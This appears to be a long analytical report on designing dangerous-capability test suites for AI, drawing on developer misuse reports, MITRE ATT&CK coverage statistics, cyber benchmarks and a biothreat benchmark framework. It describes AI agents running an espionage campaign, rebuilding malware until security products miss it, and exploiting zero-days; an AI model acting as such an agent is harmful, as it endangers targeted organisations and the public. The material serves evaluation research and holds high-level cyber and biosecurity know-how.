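The rates are rough. If there were nine reconnaissance challenges, the model solved one, and one more success would have doubled the rate. The clusters may also differ in difficulty. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better on operational security partly because those challenges depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. The gap between 40% and 6.25% may therefore reflect the format of the challenges as well as the kinds of attack that AI helps with most.

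### Cyber capability in late 2026

The Gemini 2.0 Flash scores are now out of date. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that new models were easily beating the older cyber benchmarks. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said the company's AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had by then found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser without human help. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported further progress on capture-the-flag exercises and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

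Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and the evidence on them differs. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index, and most of those benchmarks measure exploitation. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI called this a clear jump in the ability to exploit flaws.

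The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but some of the rise may have come from organisations searching more, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for its models to those that used Mythos Preview to secure their software. The model also added little where others had already searched thoroughly. In curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this task were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

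This difference in certainty partly reflects which tests exist. Epoch AI found no benchmark for spotting flaws in source code on which models still had much room to improve. An average of the available cyber benchmarks mostly measures exploitation, whether or not that is the step where attackers get stuck.

Of the four clusters, Gemini 2.0 Flash was weakest at exploitation, but about a year later exploitation showed the clearest jump in capability. By September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that its model Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A test maker who dropped exploitation in 2025 because models were bad at it would have missed the most important change.

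### What developers count in their misuse reports

Other developers have records that a test maker could use as a sampling frame. The most detailed count is in Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The team matched 13,873 observations of user behaviour to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques that doesn't yet include one for an AI system running an attack by itself. The accounts aren't a random sample even of those that Anthropic banned, because the team chose ones with enough detail to classify.

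The most common single technique was malware development, which appeared in 560 of the 832 accounts (67%). Avoiding defences, a broader category that covers many techniques, appeared in 84%. Lateral movement, which means going from one machine to another inside a network, appeared in only 6.5% of accounts and made up 0.7% of observations, so its frequency depends heavily on which of these the test maker counts. A suite of 100 items drawn at random in proportion to the observations would have about an even chance of including nothing on lateral movement.

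Seeking help with lateral movement was the strongest marker of a dangerous user. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The 54 users who sought this help averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 across all users. Common techniques such as targeted phishing were about as frequent among the lowest-risk users as among the highest-risk ones. The scoring method may explain part of this pattern, because it gives late-stage techniques like lateral movement a high weight. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that the most common techniques are the ones to test.

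The score adds the user's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. Guru and colleagues chose to add these parts so that a user who has built working malware but has no known victim doesn't score zero. They accept that the scores rank cases by how much attention they deserve and don't predict whether an attack will succeed, so a test maker shouldn't treat the scores as estimates of expected harm.

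The highest score, 100, went to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used an AI agent to run most of an espionage campaign. The group used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts, but it stood out because its agent linked those techniques into a complete attack and made decisions along the way. Guru and colleagues point out that a table of technique frequencies can't capture this. A suite that draws techniques one at a time from such a table would also miss it. Testing the linking would require long exercises in simulated networks, where the UK's testers saw the larger improvement in Mythos Preview.

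Most misuse reports contain case studies instead of counts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but are the most notable and novel it has found, so the number of cases in each area doesn't measure how common that misuse is. The cases are more useful as a source of new test scenarios. In one case, a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware until it went undetected.

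OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, covers mostly scams and covert influence operations. A suite based on OpenAI's cases would therefore look quite different from one based on Anthropic's. The difference could come from who uses each company's models, what its investigators look for, or what it decides to publish, and an outsider can't tell which.

Each developer also sees only part of an attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers usually combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. OpenAI's 2025 report of the same title describes an influence operation, likely of Russian origin, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI could record the prompts but could not see the videos.

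Google sees a wider range of cyberattacks because its Mandiant unit also investigates break-ins, including those in which the attacker used another company's model. In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of autonomous AI agents.

Attempts to misuse AI in biology are difficult even to count. In *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative welcomes Anthropic's September report because debates about AI and biological risk so often rest on hypotheticals, but also repeats Anthropic's caution that beneficial and harmful uses of biological knowledge are often hard to tell apart. Two analysts with the same logs could count very different numbers of attempts, depending on how they judge the users' intentions. Misjudging intentions matters more here than in fraud because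 there are so few cases.

### Public incident databases

Incident databases collect reported cases from many companies and countries, usually from the news. They aren't limited to one developer's logs, but they include only events that became public.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorted 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database into nine categories. Misuse accounted for 81 incidents (61%), unreliable outputs such as invented facts for 36 (27%) and supply chain problems for 7 (5%). The other six categories, which include adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model go wrong), accounted for the remaining nine. Huwyler concluded that academic research concentrates too much on adversarial attacks, while misuse and unreliable outputs account for most incidents in practice.

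If this is right, a suite based on the academic literature would have the wrong mix of items. But the evidence is weak, because Huwyler doesn't count how many academic papers deal with each category. Huwyler also files jailbreaks and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads) under misuse, although many researchers would call them adversarial attacks. Moving them to that category would narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

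The study also contradicts itself. Its methods section gives the period as 2019 to 2025 and lists unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures, but its results section gives 30 May to 17 November 2025 and ranks misuse first, with few cases of bias. Huwyler attributes the low count for bias to underreporting, since companies often don't disclose such failures. The 61% is therefore best read as misuse's share of the cases reported over about six months.

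A database of this kind can help a test maker notice a type of misuse that a suite has left out. But it is a poor source of weights for a dangerous capability suite, because it mixes attacks with accidents, and because a fake video of a celebrity is far more likely to make the news than a quiet break-in.

### Why attacks can be missing from the record

A record of misuse shows what attackers could do, or at least thought worth trying, with the tools they had. A new model matters most if it changes that. Rodriguez and colleagues see the main risk as AI sharply reducing the time or skill needed for the hardest stages of an attack, such as finding an unknown flaw, which can take an expert months. Because these stages are so demanding, only well-funded groups have attempted attacks that depend on them, and such attacks are rare in the record. A test suite weighted by past frequency would include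 few items based on them, even though a capable model could make the greatest difference there.

This means the number of attempts in the formula for added harm isn't independent of the rise in the success rate. Suppose 10 groups a year attempt an attack that requires a rare specialist, and a new model can do the specialist's work. If 500 groups can then attempt it, a weight based on the old count is 50 times too small.

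In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) describe three ways to assess misuse: whether a system can do something harmful at all, how well it does it, and whether people use it that way in practice, which they call observed use. They caution that evidence of observed use may not carry over to newer systems, because attackers' intentions and models' capabilities both change. They add that this evidence is incomplete, since a lot of misuse goes undetected, and that the analysis is biased if the undetected cases differ from the detected ones.

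Investigators probably detect a smaller share of skilled attacks than of crude ones, because skilled attackers are better at hiding. Suppose there are 900 crude attacks and 100 skilled ones in a year, and investigators detect half of the crude ones but only 5% of the skilled ones. The record would then contain 450 crude attacks and 5 skilled ones, so skilled attacks would make up about 1% of the record but 10% of all attacks. Ten years of data collected in the same way would contain ten times as many cases but have the same bias. If investigators knew the detection rates, they could correct for the bias by giving each skilled case ten times the weight of a crude one, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely to be sampled than others. But nobody knows those rates, and weighting can't correct for kinds of attack that investigators never detect.

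Misuse of models that anyone can download is especially hard to detect, because it doesn't appear in the developer's logs. Investigators have to look for it in criminal forums, leaked chats or evidence left by an attack.

Safeguards also distort the record. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved the company's most capable classes of model. Anthropic attributes this to safeguards that greatly limit those models' help with harmful cyber tasks. Attackers may also have had less access to them or found weaker models good enough. The report can't show what people would do with the strongest models if the safeguards failed, which is one of the main things people run dangerous capability tests to learn.

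### Attempts, updates and likely benefit

Experts who ignore records of misuse can also misjudge threats. Goldstein and Sastry recall that American officials in the 1980s worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks. Instead, the threat came from criminals who used encryption to hide from the police. Records of who misuses a system, and for what, can correct mistakes like this. Test makers also have several ways to reduce the lag between these records and what new models make possible.

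One option is to count attempts as well as successes, as Google DeepMind did with its 12,000 cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes the operation that later got the top risk score. It reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and that investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. A record of successes alone would have left out most of those attempts.

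Failed attempts are useful because they show what attackers want before a model can provide it. If users keep asking for help with a task and models keep failing at it, the task belongs in the next suite, since the next model may succeed. But drawing tests from failed attempts only covers attacks that somebody has asked about. People seldom request help with something they assume is impossible, and careful attackers may hide a request by splitting it into harmless-looking parts.

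Frequent updates also help. Rodriguez and colleagues promised to keep revising their attack types, bottlenecks and tests as misuse and models changed. Data for such updates now arrive regularly, since Google alone published reports on AI misuse in February, May, September and November 2026. Findings can change a lot between reports. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks that discovering the exploit may have prevented this.

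A test suite weighted by how often each technique appears can miss a change in danger, even if its weights are kept up to date. Guru and colleagues found that the most common techniques stayed much the same between the two halves of the year they studied, while the share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Better detection may explain some of the rise, but a suite weighted by technique frequency would hardly have changed over that period.

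Updating the test suite also makes models harder to compare, because a higher score on new items may only mean that they are easier. Evaluators can avoid this by also running the old model on the new items. Rare, catastrophic attacks pose a more basic problem, because evaluators update the suite only after an attack has happened.

The third remedy is to favour attacks that AI is likely to make easier, whether or not they are common today. Google DeepMind did this sensibly by surveying experts on how much work each phase takes a person without AI. The answers don't depend on current models' abilities, so a phase can count as a bottleneck even if every model fails at it. The list of seven included zero-day attacks, so Google DeepMind's basket already had a category for the kind of exploit that Google found in 2026. However, the estimates came from only ten experts at one company, and experts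 who know today's attacks well may still misjudge which steps AI will make easy.

The survey also depended on detailed accounts of past attacks, because the experts estimated the cost of repeating them. No such account exists for a kind of attack that nobody has carried out, so the experts would have to imagine the steps before they could say which are hard.

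## What catalogues of attack techniques leave out

Test makers who need accounts of past cyberattacks often turn to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that Anthropic used to classify its banned accounts. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, created it in 2013 for exercises in which one of its teams imitated known hackers and another tried to detect them. Both teams needed the same names for the same actions. The first public edition, in 2015, had 96 techniques. The October edition for company networks, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), has 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques.

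*MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) uses password theft to explain the catalogue's levels. The tactic is the attacker's goal, here getting credentials. The technique is the means, such as copying credentials out of the operating system, and a sub-technique is a more specific version, such as copying them from the memory of one Windows process. A procedure is the exact way a particular group does it, with its own tools and commands.

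ATT&CK is a convenient sampling frame because it is free and long, and its tactics follow an attack from start to finish. The Frontier Model Forum lists it among the frameworks that companies often use to model AI-enabled cyberattacks. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), a study of AI in penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), used it to choose subtasks and argued that this ensured breadth. Testers who sample this way might then report that their suite "covers 60% of ATT&CK", which readers could easily mistake for coverage of the threat domain.

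### Ranking the techniques

Few teams can test 227 techniques properly, so they need to prioritise. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense runs Sightings, a collection of detected attacker actions that security companies and other organisations volunteer. According to Microsoft, the first round recorded 1.1 million sightings of 184 techniques between April 2019 and July 2021. According to the Center's *Key Results*, the second added about 1.6 million up to September 2023 and included 173 of the 201 main techniques then in the catalogue.

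These samples are very large but not random. Software generated most of the records, and nobody checked the labels by hand. The Center also warns that a technique may become more common in the data only because defenders have got better at detecting it.

Sightings feeds into a ranking method called *Top ATT&CK Techniques*, which combines three scores. Prevalence is how often attackers use a technique. The choke point score reflects how many different attack paths pass through it. Actionability is how much defenders can do about it with publicly available means. Techniques with more known detections and mitigations get more weight, according to Picus Security's *Adoption Spotlight Top ATT&CK Techniques*.

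None of the three is severity. Microsoft, which helped develop the method, mentions "Damage Impact" only as a subjective filter for future work. A test maker who took the top of the list would therefore get a frequency-based suite with two adjustments, both of which suit defenders better than capability testers.

Actionability is the worse fit. If two techniques are equally common and central, but defenders have 20 public rules for detecting one and none for the other, the method ranks the one with rules higher. That makes sense for a security team that needs to act soon. It is close to backwards for a capability suite, because help with the technique that has no detection rules could do more damage. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) ranks techniques the other way. It puts a technique in the top tier if at least ten attackers or other entities use it, but six are enough if the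 catalogue lists two or fewer sources of data for detecting it.

A choke point, which many attacks pass through, also isn't necessarily a bottleneck, where attackers get stuck. Attackers who have just broken into a computer commonly check its network settings, which takes one standard Windows command. Many attacks may include this step, but a model that can do it provides almost no uplift because attackers can already do it easily. Choke points are more useful for supporting claims that a model lacks a capability. If every attack in some class really requires a difficult step and the model can't perform it, the test maker has evidence about the whole class.

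Adding a severity score to each technique wouldn't be a simple fix, because severity depends mostly on the whole attack and its target. Encrypting files is the same technique whether the victim is a photographer or a hospital, but it can do much more harm at the hospital. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) examined the rules that three commercial security products use to raise alarms. They found that rules for the same technique had widely varying risk and severity scores, even within one product.

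The Center's separate list for ransomware suggests a better approach. The Center first chose 22 ransomware attacks and then ranked the techniques in them. A test maker could similarly start with attacks on water or power systems and use frequency only within that class. The record of such attacks would be short, though, and would omit attacks that nobody has tried.

### Techniques that nobody reports

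The security research firm Cyentia compared 22 public sources of ATT&CK statistics, mostly from 2022 and early 2023, in *Multi-Source Analysis of Top ATT&CK Techniques* (2023). Just over a third of the catalogue's 193 techniques appeared in none of the sources. 85% of the sub-techniques were also missing, partly because many sources don't report sub-techniques. According to Cyentia, all 22 sources based their statistics on frequency, and none broke techniques down by financial losses, downtime or stolen records, so a test maker who wanted to weight techniques by severity would have had little data to use.

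A technique can be in use even if these sources don't record it. The second round of Sightings, which collected detections directly, included 86% of techniques. The sources also cover different parts of an attack. Nine of the ten most frequent techniques in reports based on public information were not in the top ten of any other kind of source. One source recorded file encryption in 100% of cases because it covered only ransomware.

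Reporting was thinnest on what attackers do before they reach the victim's network, because the victim has no sensors outside it. Cyentia's sources didn't report Develop Capabilities, a technique that includes writing malware, yet Guru and colleagues found that 574 of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned had used AI for it, more than for any other technique. Remote Services, which covers logging in to other machines on a network, ranked eighth in Cyentia's overall list, but fewer than 12 of the banned accounts used AI for it.

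| Technique | In Cyentia's 22 sources | In Anthropic's 832 banned accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Develop Capabilities | Not reported | 574 accounts, the most common |
| Remote Services | Eighth most frequent | Fewer than 12 accounts |

The two datasets come from different years, and Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to classify, but the contrast is still large enough to matter. A suite could include every technique that any of Cyentia's sources reported, and so cover 64% of that edition of ATT&CK, without having any items on malware development.

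Other attacks are missing from the catalogue itself. Strom and colleagues explain that MITRE draws mainly on public reports, although most incidents that defenders discover never become public. MITRE also uses offensive research, but tries to avoid theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to use because they are too difficult or not useful enough. This is sensible for defenders with limited time, but a capability test is partly meant to find out whether AI has made a difficult technique easy.

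The catalogue can also omit a whole type of harm. MITRE designed ATT&CK around the theft of information and added a tactic for destroying data or disrupting systems only in 2019, two years after the WannaCry attack shut down hospital computers. A test suite that covered all of ATT&CK in 2018 could have contained no tests for such attacks.

MITRE also added AI-enabled techniques to its catalogue four months after Guru and colleagues noted that it had no entry for attacks run by AI. It included an account of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. These additions narrow the gap, but a test suite based on the catalogue will usually lag behind the attacks in use.

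Updates to the catalogue also change a suite's coverage percentage, so the figure means little unless the test maker names the edition. A suite that tests the same 100 techniques would cover 52% of the edition Cyentia used and 44% of the current one. In April 2026, MITRE split the tactic of avoiding defences in two, which could also have changed the share of tactics a suite covers.

### Many ways to perform one technique

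Even a technique that appears in the suite may be mostly untested, because nobody can list in advance all the procedures an attacker could use to carry it out. Strom and colleagues give the example of an attacker looking up a computer's network settings. A defender who watches only for the usual Windows command will miss an attacker who gets the same details through PowerShell, a scripting tool, though both procedures belong to one technique.

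Virkud and colleagues studied a total of 2,251 detection rules from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic as of October 2022. Each product covered between 48% and 55% of the techniques then in ATT&CK. For the two products with risk scores, coverage fell to about 25% when the researchers counted only high-risk rules. About half of those two products' apparent coverage therefore came from rules that analysts would be less likely to act on.

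The researchers then found 37 named threats, such as a type of malware or a hacking group, that at least two products had rules for. For 19 of them, no two products shared a technique label, and the labels agreed completely for only one. Some disagreement is natural, because a hacking group does many things and each product may detect a different one, but the labels differed even when the rules were almost identical. For example, Elastic and Splunk both had a rule for suspicious use of a tool that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labelled this use as a way to control the infected machine, and Splunk labelled it as a way to smuggle data out.

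Virkud and colleagues consider both labels reasonable. The same labelling problem applies to AI tests, although the study covers only three products at one point in time and its findings concern alarms. Two teams with the same 50 tasks could map them to different techniques and publish different coverage figures. A 2025 review, *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward*, likewise describes mapping real behaviour to techniques as subjective and prone to bias.

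With 227 tasks, one for each technique, a test developer could report 100% coverage of the current catalogue. If each task used at most one sub-technique, more than half of the 479 sub-techniques would be untested. Each technique's result would also depend on a single procedure in a single setting.

The setting alone can greatly change how often an attack technique succeeds. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests persistence, which means keeping access to a computer after events such as a restart. Persistence is only one of the 15 tactics in ATT&CK, but the benchmark has 203 tasks for it, based on 46 families of mechanism. Five AI agents using the same supporting software succeeded on 28% to 42% of the tasks. The researchers then switched on security controls in the 128 tasks that normally have them in practice, and the success rate was only 5.5% to 13.3%. A mapping of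 the tasks to ATT&CK would have looked the same with the controls on or off. None of the agents used the strongest models of late 2026, so the figures probably understate what AI can now do.

### Attacks as sequences of steps

An attack is a series of actions, and each one depends on what the attacker has already found or changed. ATT&CK conveys some of this by grouping techniques by goal, which Strom and colleagues argue helps defenders see how actions relate. But counting the techniques in a suite and dividing by 227 loses that information.

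There are too many possible sequences to test them all. If an attack has five steps and each could be any of the 227 techniques, there are about 600 billion sequences. Most make no sense, but no one has a list of those that do.

Results for single steps don't show how well a model would carry out a whole attack. Suppose a model succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time. If the steps are independent and it gets one try at each, it completes the attack about 35% of the time. If it can retry after a failure, it will do much better. It may do worse if it forgets a password it found six steps earlier. *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security* (Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of mistake as a particular difficulty for language models. A human attacker might also carry out the one step the model can't, so the model's failure on that step would matter little.

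In Chen and colleagues' results, the success rate depends heavily on the last step a test checks. The model GLM-5.2 wrote valid files for keeping access in 58.6% of tasks and got the operating system to register them in 43.3%. It passed the whole test, which included surviving disruptions without damaging the computer's normal functions, in 31.5%. Checking only the files would have nearly doubled the reported success rate.

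Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* addresses this problem by testing scenarios with several connected stages, on the grounds that isolated tasks miss the dependencies in real campaigns. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has a project called Attack Flow for recording whole attacks, including the conditions that link their steps. Test designers could sample attack sequences from such records, but only sequences that somebody has observed.

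### Which stages AI benchmarks test

Missotten and colleagues mapped six benchmarks for AI hacking to ATT&CK and calculated what share of each benchmark's tasks represented each tactic. For five, they used information published by the benchmark's makers, and they mapped the sixth, MHBench, themselves from descriptions of its environments.

| Benchmark | Getting in | After getting in | Of which persistence | Of which lateral movement |
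|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Pentest-Benchmark | 69% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| NYU CTF Bench | 7% | 25% | 11% | 0% |
| 3CB | 13% | 33% | 7% | 7% |
| GoAD | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| AutoAttacker | 28% | 28% | 11% | 6% |
| MHBench | 17% | 42% | 0% | 11% |

"Getting in" combines three tactics, from scouting the target to gaining initial access. "After getting in" combines persistence, privilege escalation, lateral movement and data collection. The remaining tactics can occur at several stages, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

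Missotten and colleagues conclude that benchmarks under-test what happens after the break-in. The totals alone don't show this, because five of the six benchmarks give the later stage at least as large a share as the earlier one. The argument depends on an estimate that attackers spend about 80% of their time on lateral movement, which comes from a security vendor's 2016 white paper that is no longer online. They also report that victims in 2024 took a median of 11 days to detect an intruder, but that figure includes any time when the attacker had access and wasn't working.

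The evidence on specific tactics is stronger. Two of the benchmarks have no lateral movement tasks, and three have no persistence tasks. A benchmark can also include a tactic but test little of it. 3CB has tasks for 13 of the 14 tactics then in ATT&CK, including lateral movement, but its scenarios average only about one target machine each, so a model can practise a single action but can't work its way through a network. MHBench is more realistic in this respect, with 25 to 50 machines in each of its ten environments, but none of them run Windows, which most companies use.

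Work from 2026 points to the same omissions. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) criticises Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, for leaving out networks of several machines, and therefore much of lateral movement. It offers a test environment for lateral movement. Chen and colleagues found that most cyber benchmarks stop once the attacker has gained access.

These omissions are worrying because, in Anthropic's data, lateral movement was rare but the strongest marker of a high-risk user. A benchmark that left it out could still cover 14 of 15 tactics, or 93%, while missing the one that might matter most for a decision about release.

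### The maintainers' defence

MITRE never promised that ATT&CK would be complete. Strom and colleagues present it as a common vocabulary that people who imitate attacks and people who defend against them can use to describe attackers' actions and goals. They say it is not a checklist and call covering every technique "unrealistic". They want anyone who claims to cover a technique to be able to explain which procedures they mean.

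When Virkud and colleagues showed MITRE staff their findings, the staff said the most common misconception about ATT&CK is that it contains every attack technique. One staff member argued that inconsistent labels might even be good. That is plausible for an investigator, who may learn from seeing the same action described in two ways, but not for someone comparing two coverage percentages. Virkud and colleagues mostly blame the way people use the catalogue, since vendors want something to advertise and buyers want a simple number. A risk assessment company told them that some of its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

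AI developers have similar reasons to like a simple number, but the vocabulary is still useful to them. Missotten and colleagues consider some form of mapping the minimum requirement for comparing benchmarks, and their own mapping exposed the missing lateral movement tasks. A developer could likewise use ATT&CK to find what its test suite lacks. If it also wants to publish a figure, it should name the edition, list the procedures it tested for each technique and state which steps the model had to link together.

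This would make the claim honest, but the claim still wouldn't cover attacks that nobody has observed. In cybersecurity, there are few enough of these that a catalogue of past behaviour is a reasonable starting point. Biology has very few attacks to catalogue, so test makers there have built hierarchies of threats largely from expert knowledge.

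## Test suites built from experts' worst cases

Test makers in biology, and often in chemistry, usually combine several methods to turn experts' knowledge into test items. In threat modelling, experts work out the steps that lead from an attacker's intention to the harm. In structured elicitation, organisers put the same questions to each expert under fixed rules and merge the answers, so the most talkative experts have less influence on the result. Red teamers write down what they would ask a model if they were the attacker. Test makers then drop candidate items that duplicate others or couldn't reveal any uplift.

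The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework uses all of these methods. Researchers at the companies Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group described it in three papers in 2025, and so far it covers only bacteria. They built it because they saw three faults in earlier suites.

### Three faults in earlier suites

The closest earlier suite is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. According to Zhang, its makers distinguish three levels of increasingly hazardous knowledge, from general knowledge of the field to weapons-specific knowledge. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) consider such work a useful baseline but object to how it treats threats.

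A low score on a suite of scattered questions can be falsely reassuring. Suppose a model fails 75% of the questions, but the 25% it gets right add up to fairly complete instructions for one part of an attack. The model could then take an attacker through that whole part. Questions that rest on the same underlying knowledge can also exaggerate a model's progress, because one small improvement can raise its score on 10 or 20 of them at once.

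Grouping the questions by task helps only if the test maker also knows which answers an attacker could find elsewhere. In a hypothetical suite of ten tasks with ten questions each, model A answers six questions correctly on every task, while model B answers all ten on one task and none on the others. A scores 60 and B scores 10, but only B covers a complete task. However, if attackers can find eight of the ten answers for each task in a textbook, they need the model for only two. If A's correct answers fall at random, it supplies both missing answers for about a third of the tasks, while B does so for only one task, so A is more dangerous.

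Earlier suites also neglect attackers with little skill. A state that wants to modify an organism would ask a model very different questions than would a small group of extremists trying to obtain any agent at all. Ackerman and colleagues think WMDP focuses more on sophisticated attackers. They argue for including low-skill groups because these groups are more likely to attempt an attack, gain more from a model's help, and can still do substantial harm.

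Those reasons match the three factors in the formula for added harm: attempts, the rise in the success rate, and harm per success. The point about attempts is an argument from frequency, in a field where test makers mostly choose threats by severity. But Ackerman and colleagues give no attack rates, and the source they cite is an encyclopedia article that Ackerman co-wrote.

Whether a suite should devote more items to low-skill attackers depends on how much less harm they would do than sophisticated ones. Suppose 20 low-skill groups try in a decade, each success would do 100 units of harm, and a model raises each group's chance of success by 5 percentage points. The model then adds 100 units of expected harm. One state programme also tries, but it already employs specialists, so the model raises its chance by only half a percentage point. If the programme's success would do 10,000 units of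 harm, the model adds 50 units there, and the low-skill groups matter more. At 100,000 units, it adds 500, and a suite built around sophisticated weapons is easier to justify.

The remaining fault is that suites leave out non-biological steps, such as choosing a target and avoiding detection. These steps interact with the biology, since the agent can determine which targets are feasible. Ackerman and colleagues say frontier models gave a lot of operational help in their earlier experiments, but confidentiality kept them from publishing details. They also want suites to cover the decision to attack, because access to a capable model may make people more confident and so lead more of them to try.

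### From category to prompt

The framework breaks an attack into five levels. The broadest levels describe stages of activity, and the narrowest gives the exact words a tester enters into a model.

| Level | What it contains | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Category | A broad stage of an attack | 9 |
| Element | A part of a category | 27 |
| Task | An activity that helps complete an element | 117 |
| Query | A question an attacker might ask to complete a task | 1,361 |
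| Prompt | The exact wording given to the model | 1,010 |

The team drafted the categories and elements, and ten biosecurity experts reviewed the draft, looking especially for gaps. The experts' current and former employers included the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction, the US National Intelligence Council and a medical school. The same experts then listed the tasks, trying to name activities that would stay much the same for at least five years. They recorded whether each task was essential or merely helpful, and how much a language model might assist with it.

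Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical training in biology then wrote the queries. The untrained writers were included to ask the kind of question an attacker without expertise might ask. At least three people worked on each task, or five if the experts thought AI could help extensively. This staffing rule put more effort where uplift seemed likely, much as importance sampling would, but it relied on biosecurity experts' guesses about how much AI could help.

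The writers produced 2,991 queries. Researchers removed those that were unclear or easy to answer without AI, merged those with the same meaning, and set aside some that were too specific, leaving 1,361.

| Category | Tasks | Queries | Share of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to use a biological weapon | 15 | 181 | 13% |
| Target selection | 7 | 91 | 7% |
| Choice of agent | 8 | 133 | 10% |
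| Acquisition | 24 | 279 | 20% |
| Production | 20 | 268 | 20% |
| Weaponization | 10 | 113 | 8% |
| Delivery and execution | 15 | 171 | 13% |
| Attack enhancement | 5 | 30 | 2% |
| Operational security | 13 | 95 | 7% |

These shares mostly follow the number of tasks the experts listed, because each writer aimed for roughly 5 to 15 queries per task. Nobody set them by severity or frequency. If the final prompts have similar proportions, a single overall score would give acquisition about nine times the weight of attack enhancement. Testers can easily avoid this by reporting a separate result for each task and category, since the hierarchy assigns every prompt to both.

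The experts' label of "essential" could be more useful than the shares, because a model's failure on a task with that label might support an absence claim. The experts also noted which tasks apply only to certain agents, objectives or routes to a weapon, so a tester could look for tasks that are essential for all of them.

The researchers also removed queries about terrorism in general, keeping them for possible use in other suites. This makes the suite more specific to biology, but it partly restores the fault they had criticised. An attacker using a biological weapon may also need general help, such as with covert communication, and a model that provides it would not score higher on this suite.

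### Seven thousand candidates and 1,010 items

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the queries became prompts. The researchers collected more than 7,000 candidates from people who wrote prompts on the web, from red teaming and from existing benchmarks. The first paper's plan was for red teamers with different levels of skill to play various kinds of attacker in simulated scenarios. The researchers then removed duplicates, checked whether each prompt would indicate uplift and checked quality, which left 1,010 prompts, about one in seven.

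The plan was to check for uplift by trying to answer each prompt with non-AI search tools. If the answer is hard to find that way, a model that gives it accurately and in detail provides help that a search engine doesn't.

However, the filter may work against the effort to include low-skill attackers. Ackerman and colleagues expect a small group of extremists to ask fairly basic questions, which are the ones a search engine is most likely to answer. A novice might still benefit from a model that finds and organises the answers in minutes. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that much faster searching would be a form of uplift, but a check based only on whether the answer is easy to find might miss it.

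The baseline is also a world without AI, much like OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools. To measure what one more release would add, testers would have to run older models on the same 1,010 prompts.

Removing duplicates makes sense for coverage, but it discards information about frequency. If ten writers independently think of the same question, an attacker is probably more likely to ask it than one that only a single writer thought of. A test maker could keep one copy of each question and record how many people proposed it. That count would be a poor substitute for data on real attackers, but it would be easy to record.

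In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, the last paper of the series, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) ran the prompts on one frontier model and had people evaluate the answers. They concluded that the suite is a viable way to assess risk quickly and identify its sources. A pilot with one model can show that the procedure works, but not whether real attackers would have more success with models that score higher.

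### Steps, ambiguous questions and company thresholds

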